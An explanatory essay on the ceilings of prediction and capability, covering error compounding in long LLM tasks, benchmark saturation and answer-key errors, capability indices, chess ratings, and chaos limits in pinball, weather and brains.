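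Sinha and colleagues tested how far the formula's assumptions hold for real models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the instructions fully determine the answer, so none of the failures come from randomness in the environment. Most of the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models could not reason before answering, even the best had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

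Accuracy fell as the series went on, partly because the models could see their own earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record of the conversation, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results because the checks used up their context and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors, so correcting errors lets models complete longer tasks only if the checks are reliable.

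In a harder version, the models received many words at once and could reason first. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% accuracy per step. GPT-5 would then be less than 0.05 percentage points more accurate per step than Claude 4 Sonnet, yet it handled about five times as many additions. All three are 2025 models and newer ones have replaced them, but the comparison still shows that small differences in accuracy near 100% can lead to large differences in the length of task a model can complete.

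### When readers disagree about the answer

Checking is harder when the right output is partly a matter of opinion. Majumdar calls uncertainty "resolvable" if more information could remove it and "subjective" if not. A persuasive legal argument depends much more on its reader than a contract does, although the two writing tasks may look alike.

Majumdar also argues that errors spread differently in code and in creative writing. Whether a line of code is correct depends mostly on the code near it, so a program can catch a missing bracket or a wrong data type before the model writes much further. A word in a poem may work or fail because of lines that don't exist yet, and no check of the text so far can settle it. On this account, long creative pieces gain little from the error correction that makes long programs feasible. But the account covers only step-by-step generation, and a writer can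 still revise a finished draft.

As evidence, Majumdar compares top scores on published tests. On most writing tests, the best models' scores had levelled off well below full marks. Where scores had levelled off on mathematics tests, they were nearly perfect. This fits a subjective limit, but weak models or inconsistent judges could also explain it, and Majumdar acknowledges that the reliability ceiling can't be observed directly.

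The subjective part limits agreement with readers rather than ability. Suppose readers split 60 to 40 over which of two endings to a story is better. A writer who has to choose one ending for everybody can please at most 60% of them, but one who learns each reader's taste can please them all. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable. If some readers can't say which ending they prefer, or change their minds by the next day, more intelligence won't produce the "right" ending, but it is hard to call that a failure of the writer.

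### Proofs and the cost of calculation

Mathematics is at the opposite extreme, with no entropy in its answers. A computer can also check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so an AI system that rarely succeeds on any one attempt can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions ten solutions from one internal OpenAI model, including a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite-dimensional algebras. By 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November Alpöge and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about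 how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI and Anthropic also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

Human mathematicians were evidently far from the ceiling on questions like these. Nobody knows how far the AI systems are from it, since an unsolved problem may need a longer search, a new idea or a proof too long for any computer to write down. The evidence covers problems that people had already stated precisely and whose solutions can be checked. It shows how much room for improvement there can be when the environment adds no noise, but it doesn't apply directly to fields where the environment is noisy.

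A few of the new results prove ceilings. Another concerns the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² operations for n samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n, and for sixty years nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes fewer operations, although *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the improvement "VERY theoretical".

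On 24 November, OpenAI proved how far such improvements can go. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result, which applies to linear circuits, calculations in which every step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. For n samples, the minimum number of operations is n times the square root of log n, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean version of the proof. For a million samples, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible linear circuit would therefore use about 4.5 times fewer operations than the 1965 method, and no amount of intelligence could find a better one.

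For matrix multiplication, the limit turned out to be closer than many experts had expected. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, grows as n^ω, where the exponent ω is 3 for the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen lowered it to 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many researchers came to believe that the lowest possible value was 2. OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. This refutes the conjecture that matrices could be multiplied almost as fast as their entries can be written down (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, by 7 with Strassen's, and by about 4.8 with the best possible method. If the conjecture were true, the best possible factor would be about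 4.

Both are limits of computation and have nothing to do with randomness. A proved limit of this kind is permanent, but a conjectured one may not be. For example, many claims that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly were based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until OpenAI disproved it in October. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that this doesn't make every hard problem easy or show that P equals NP. Even the proved limits apply only to the exact task. Computing an approximate Fourier transform, or the transform of a signal known to contain just a few frequencies, is a different problem and may require much less computation.

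## What a saturated benchmark shows

Scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, rose quickly and then levelled off. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close together near the top that it no longer separates them. Randomness in the world is only one of several possible causes of a flat score, so saturation alone does not show a ceiling on ability.

| Cause | Pattern of scores | How to check |
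|---|---|---|
| The scale ends at 100% | Leading models near full marks | Compare error rates: going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten |
| The questions have become too easy | Leading models near full marks | Add harder questions and see whether the models separate |
| The answer key is wrong or ambiguous | Scores level off below 100%, and good models often agree on the same "wrong" answer | Ask experts to recheck the disputed questions |
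| Current models share a weakness | Scores bunch together well below 100% | See whether a new kind of model does better |
| The outcomes are random | Scores level off below the maximum even with a perfect key | Ask whether the same information could have led to a different outcome |

A plateau on a benchmark can be evidence of environmental entropy only if the outcomes are random. An algebra question has the same answer every time, so a plateau on an algebra test must have another cause. ForecastBench, which tests predictions of future events, is an exception among well-known benchmarks because randomness sets its ceiling.

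OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Even a far more capable model could score only slightly higher on either.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce, to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches zero as their scores spread out. The index was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

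That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the effect of chance. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%. The index is then 0.89, but it would be 0.03 if all 1,000 questions counted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same one of the five classes.

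The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models scoring between 49% and 51% on the same test would give it a value of 0.98. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for cases where scores are also near the highest level the test allows. They add that the two are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of that level are rare. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore start to distinguish between models again when a new kind of model appears.

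### Errors in the answer key

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. The problems included wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test questions that had leaked into training data. The affected benchmarks were more saturated on average, but they were also older, so the problems may not have caused the saturation.

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that about 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error. The figure for the virology section was 57%.

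Correcting a benchmark's answer key can change which model looks best. On the mislabelled pictures in ImageNet, large models scored higher than small ones under the original labels, but small models often did better once the labels were corrected. The large models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. The ranking across the whole test changed little because only a small minority of the pictures were mislabelled. On MMLU, removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of leading models in some subjects.

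Programming tests have a similar problem when the program that marks the answers is too strict. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

If 6% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 94%, and one that scores 97% has probably learned some of the mistakes. A plateau at 94% would then look just like the effect of a small amount of randomness, but people can remove this plateau by correcting the key, without learning anything new about the world.

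### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives this as the reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic fields. In the first published results, in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The exam went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in under two years, although some of the gain came from tools, which Claude Fable 5.2 could use and the early models could not.

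The makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 30 of every 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the rest, the models will fail nearly all of the 30 and 194 of the other 970. Unless reviewers catch them, questions with a wrong key will rise from 3% of those submitted to about 13% of those that pass the filter.

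Some of the exam's official answers seem to be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers found in their own review that experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers on the public set. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if that 15% were all wrong, a perfectly informed model would score about 85%, and 74.2% would be much closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

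The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, probably because of the disputed answers. Nobody can interpret a score of 80% or 90% without knowing how many of the answers marked wrong are actually wrong. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first on the refined set and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so the set still separated the two strongest public models.

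### Putting many tests on one scale

A harder test restores the differences between models, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the old test. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, solves this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

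expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is how sharply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well but saturates sooner.

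The formula can be turned round to give capability from a score:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A gets 90% on the first and 50% on the second. Since ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.2, and dividing by the slope gives 22, A is 22 points above the first benchmark's difficulty. A is level with the second's difficulty, so the second benchmark is 22 points harder. Model B has taken only the second and got 90%, which puts it 22 points above A. The formula predicts that B would get 98.8% on the first. When B's successors get full marks on both, testers can add a third benchmark to extend the scale upwards.

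A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores rather than a full set, because most models had been run on only some of the tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, and Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark may prevent this. In the example above, a model that answered every question correctly but scored 90% because of errors in the answer key would seem to be only 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Results on other benchmarks reduce this underestimate, but only if some of them are hard enough to show the model's real level.

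### Fourteen points a year

The best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The period began with the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The best models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. Many individual benchmarks saturated in the same period, so their scores were flat because of the tests' limits, not because progress had stopped.

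Continuing the trend gives 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, at the top of the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But Epoch refits the whole scale as results come in, which also changes older models' scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November its score had risen to 169. Some of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend may therefore come from the refit.

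A single number also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 for software engineering, despite a lower overall score.

The order of models on the scale is fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler formula, in which every task has the same slope, to a separate collection of results. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. The distances between models are less certain because they depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch some gaps relative to others. The choice of tests also matters, because people tend to write new tests on which current models differ.

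ECI points are not units of usefulness either. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model finishes half the time. If that relation has held, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold increase in the time horizon each year. Epoch accepts that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores of any model.

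The ECI's formula sets no maximum, but that doesn't show that ability has no maximum. The rise of the index is good evidence that models had not reached a ceiling on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, but it is poor evidence about tasks where randomness matters.

### Elo and perfect play

Chess has a true ceiling, because in every position at least one move leads to the best result the player can force. Elo ratings use the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of a test's difficulty. For players rated R_A and R_B, the share of the points A can expect (a draw counts as half a point) is

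1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten estimates how far a strong chess player can be from perfect play. Suppose a player makes an inferior move 1% of the time and games last 50 moves. At least half of the games will contain no error, and in those the player should average half the points against a perfect opponent. Even if the player loses all the remaining games, they still get at least 25% of the points overall, which puts their rating no more than 200 points below perfect play. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. The best programs were then rated 3400 to 3500, so Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years.

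Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* put the top engine, Stockfish, at 3545 in late 2023. If that rating is comparable with Felten's figure of 3400 for Stockfish, the engine had gained about 25 points a year, half the earlier rate. The slowdown is consistent with engines approaching a ceiling, but the best engines have since passed 3600. Either Regan's estimate of the ceiling was too low or the rating lists use different scales.

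Ratings become less informative near the ceiling because nearly every game is a draw. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If so, a player can lose only by making a mistake, and two players who rarely make mistakes will draw almost every game. An engine that beats a rival once in a hundred games and draws the rest gets 50.5% of the points, which is a lead of 3.5 Elo points. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start games from unbalanced positions, in which one side has to defend accurately to avoid losing, much as harder questions are added to a saturated exam.

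### Is a straight line diminishing returns?

In an earlier post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten also uses chess to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power doubled every 18 months and algorithms improved at a similar pace. Exponential growth in the inputs gave only linear growth in skill. If designing better AI works the same way, Felten argues, machines that improve their own designs would progress only slightly faster than linearly.

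The objection is Ord's point that steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in strength. Every 120 points doubles a player's odds against any given opponent, so a program that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds every 2.4 years. Suppose that it starts 400 points below a champion whose strength stays the same:

| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Share of points | Points won per point lost |
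|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 16 | +400 | 91% | 10 |
| 24 | +800 | 99% | 100 |

The share of points rises by 41 percentage points in each of the first two periods and by only 8 in the third. Felten replies that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, and that Elo is the natural choice because chess officials already used it to divide human players into evenly spaced classes. Elo is a reasonable way to classify players, but it doesn't show how much a gain is worth. For someone who only wants to beat the champion, nearly all the benefit comes in the first 16 years.

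Even if the objection is right, some diminishing returns remain. At Felten's rates, each doubling of computing power came with about 75 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds therefore grew more slowly than computing power, even with the better algorithms included.

### A knight down

Games at odds, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, show how much of a disadvantage skill can offset. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2½ to 1½ in four games with small handicaps, such as a missing pawn. But in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine played without a knight. Komodo was rated about 1,000 points above Smerdon, so the Elo formula predicts that without the handicap he would score about three points in a thousand games.

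A missing knight is not always decisive, however. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, for games at odds, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games from a knight down. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself. In a lost position, every move loses against such an opponent, so the engine has little basis for choosing between them. The versions trained for odds games look for complicated positions in which a human with little time is likely to make a mistake.

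The ceiling on results in chess therefore depends on the opponent as well as the rules. Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but a player who understands an opponent's weaknesses can do better against that opponent than one who only avoids mistakes. Some disadvantages are still too great for any skill to overcome. A player with only a king left cannot win, however weak the opponent, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

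## Chaos and the limits of physical prediction

Unlike a chess position, a physical system can't be measured exactly. In some systems, even a tiny measurement error soon ruins the forecast, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular example of a butterfly whose flapping wings in Argentina cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later.

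A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet small errors about its state grow exponentially:

error at time t = ε₀ e^(λt)

Here ε₀ is the error in the first measurement, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, Δ. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

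T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

If Δ is about as large as the system's normal variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.

If errors double every day and the first measurement is accurate to 1% of the tolerance, the forecast is useful for about 6.6 days. An instrument a thousand times more accurate adds ten days, and one a million times more accurate adds twenty. Heninger and Johnson describe this as "logarithmic returns" to better measurement. If the error instead grew each day by an amount equal to the initial error, a thousandfold better measurement would make the forecast last about a thousand times as long.

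A chaotic system can still have a long prediction horizon if λ is small. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts calculates the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks.

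Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. A small error db in the aim changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the ball's new direction by twice that. The ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, so it arrives off course by at least 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

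new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an initial error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk may miss it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer with λ = ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre makes about three bounces predictable. Improving its accuracy a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more.

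AI Impacts overstates the quantum limit when it argues that quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times finer. Atomic precision is still a sensible limit in practice, because the surfaces of the ball and disks consist of atoms that vibrate with heat. The mistake hardly matters, since ten million times the precision lets us predict only ten more bounces.

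To avoid such bounces, professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that earns many points and returns the ball to them. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and AI Impacts guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

### Why weather may be worse than pinball

In pinball, a better measurement always lets us predict somewhat further ahead. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however good the measurements. Small motions of the air change faster than large ones, so errors in measuring them also spread faster. Measuring ever finer detail therefore extends the forecast by less and less time.

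Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather patterns 1,000 km across to patterns 2,000 km across. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size multiplies this time by 0.63. The error then takes 2.5 days to spread from 500 to 1,000 km, 1.6 days from 250 to 500 km, and so on. Even if the first error is infinitely small, the total time is only

4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.63) = 10.8 days.

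Forecasters who knew everything about weather patterns larger than 2 km could already predict to within two and a half hours of the maximum possible range. Lorenz's model gave a range of about an hour for single clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Tim Palmer and colleagues argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" to mean an absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however much measurements improve, rather than ordinary sensitive dependence. This limit exists only if small motions carry enough of the air's energy. If the energy falls off steeply enough at smaller scales, better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. Meteorologists widely believe that the real atmosphere has such a limit, but they have mostly had to estimate it from simulations.

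The usual estimate of how far ahead the weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

### About five more days

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated how much more weather forecasts could improve. At that time, the best single forecasts of large weather patterns were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. A forecast counts as useful here if its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed ones.

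Researchers used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km across. For each of six dates, they ran it ten times from slightly different starting states. In one set of runs, the initial differences matched the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and after 10 to 12 days the runs were as different from one another as random days of the same season. In a second set, the initial differences were a tenth as large, and reaching that point took 14 to 15 days.

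The growth of the differences closely fitted the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the variance between the runs as a share of its maximum. The α term is ordinary exponential growth. The β term is error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add even when ε is zero, and the factor (1 − ε) makes the growth level off.

The table shows how much β matters. It uses α = 0.6 per day, a starting ε of 0.01 for today's measurements, and a β of either zero or 0.0008 per day. These illustrative values roughly reproduce the results. The forecast fails when ε reaches 0.9.

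| Error in the starting state | Days until failure, β = 0 | Days until failure, β = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| 10 times smaller | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 times smaller | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 34.4 | 14.7 |

Each tenfold improvement adds nearly eight days if β is zero, but with even a tiny β, the first adds three and a half days and the rest add almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that measurements tenfold better than today's could add up to five days, and that further improvement might add only hours or minutes. Just halving today's error would add about two days.

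Small features have a much shorter horizon, under three days for patterns less than 200 km across and under ten days for those less than 1,000 km across. The horizon can also exceed two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite estimates of more than 20 days for the tropics and about 23 days for forecasts that combine many runs to average out some of the random error.

All these runs assume that the model is perfect, so the predictability horizon they give is strictly that of a simulated atmosphere. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh criticised the method partly because of model error. Sun (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answers that model error affects present forecasts but not the intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, but researchers can estimate the intrinsic limit only with a model whose errors grow realistically. Zhang and colleagues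 also ran one pair of simulations on an American model with 3 km cells. Errors grew at a similar rate, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the European model.

Other researchers doubt that the smallest scales matter so much. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the limit on regional forecasts may often come from errors in the large patterns. Estimates of the limit also vary widely, and Physics World reports one of around 129 days. Two weeks is the best-supported figure for day-to-day weather outside the tropics, but it is not a proven bound.

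### AI weather models without butterflies

Traditional forecasting models solve the equations of air flow. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a short step, often 6 to 24 hours, and then repeat that step. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that these models beat the best traditional ones on common measures in forecasts of up to 10 days and can run up to 100,000 times faster.

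Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in the starting state, and they reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also optimised 61 cases over 32 days with more precise arithmetic, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

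Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that followed. In terms of the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the information X already includes information from the outcome Y. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. But they argue that, on the standard view, no starting state should give a useful forecast so far ahead, so the existence of one counts against the two-week limit.

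This argument depends on how well GraphCast represents the atmosphere. An adjusted starting state may correct errors in the weather data, or it may compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecasts improved by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted data, which may explain part of the difference.

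Another objection is that AI models may lack the fast error growth that creates the barrier. In GraphCast, tiny errors shrink at first and then double about once a day, whereas in detailed physical simulations they grow very rapidly from the start. A model without that growth could be predictable far ahead even if the atmosphere is not. Vonich and Hakim reply that small-scale errors may have little effect on large patterns, in which case it is correct for the models to leave them out.

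In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested four AI weather models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM. Its forecasts began with far too little variation in patterns about 400 km across, and the variation did not catch up. The other three began with as much variation at that size as the physical model, so there was no growth to test. The study also covers only one five-day period.

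Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They showed this with a set of equations by Lorenz in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. AI models that learned only from the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. Models that learned from all the variables at every time step did show rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

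Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Errors in the version with 1-hour steps grew much more like errors in physical simulations, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may occur because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to reach the same day, and each step can add a new error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the missing butterfly effect an advantage for predicting large weather patterns but a flaw for studying the limits of prediction. If they are right, a long forecast from GraphCast is weak evidence about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

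In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim cast doubt on their own 30-day result in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted a small part of GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%. So a large improvement in hindsight doesn't show that the original measurements were at fault, and some of it may be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments fit only one particular stretch of weather.

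They then accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The starting state's contribution to GraphCast's forecasts fell from 79% to 31%, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. The part that helps both models is better evidence that more accurate starting states would improve forecasts, and it is consistent with the few extra days that Zhang and colleagues expect. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their earlier result means the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

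### From weather to brains

Heninger and Johnson conclude that long-range prediction of a chaotic system has a low ceiling for any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics. Every measurement has limited precision, and every theory and calculation adds errors of its own. Chaos amplifies these errors until they swamp the forecast, and more thought cannot recover information that the measurement never captured.

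Heninger and Johnson also apply this to people. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically. They think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Chaos might also make it far harder to build a working computer copy of a brain. If a neuron amplifies tiny differences among its proteins, a model that treats each neuron as a simple unit will not be accurate enough.

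They concede that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is well known. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They also concede that neurons can behave non-chaotically, and that nobody knows which kind of behaviour dominates in the brain as a whole. AI Impacts adds that an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms up to behaviour is hard to demonstrate, though it is likely in some parts of the brain at some times. People might also be controllable without being predictable.

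The case for a ceiling is therefore much weaker for brains than for weather. Calculating a horizon would require knowing λ for a whole brain and choosing a tolerance, and the result depends heavily on the tolerance. We can predict weeks ahead when a person will leave for work, even if we cannot predict a second ahead the exact millisecond at which one of their neurons will fire. A computer copy of a brain also does not need to predict the original's next thought to be intelligent, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without getting their dates right.

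Some people argue from chaos that a superintelligence could not achieve much, because plans require prediction and the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict for long. A common reply is that the same limits would have stopped people from eradicating smallpox and landing on the Moon. The argument needs a further premise, that people have already found most of the regularity in the world and only chaos is left. This premise is hard to defend because it implies that human progress is nearly over too.

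The reply refutes the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level. Heninger and Johnson don't make that claim, and they say there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room for improvement over humans. Their narrower claim still holds, because no amount of intelligence will make a pinball's path predictable for a hundred bounces. The reply shows that chaos theory can't determine how much regularity is left to find, but it doesn't establish the amount either.

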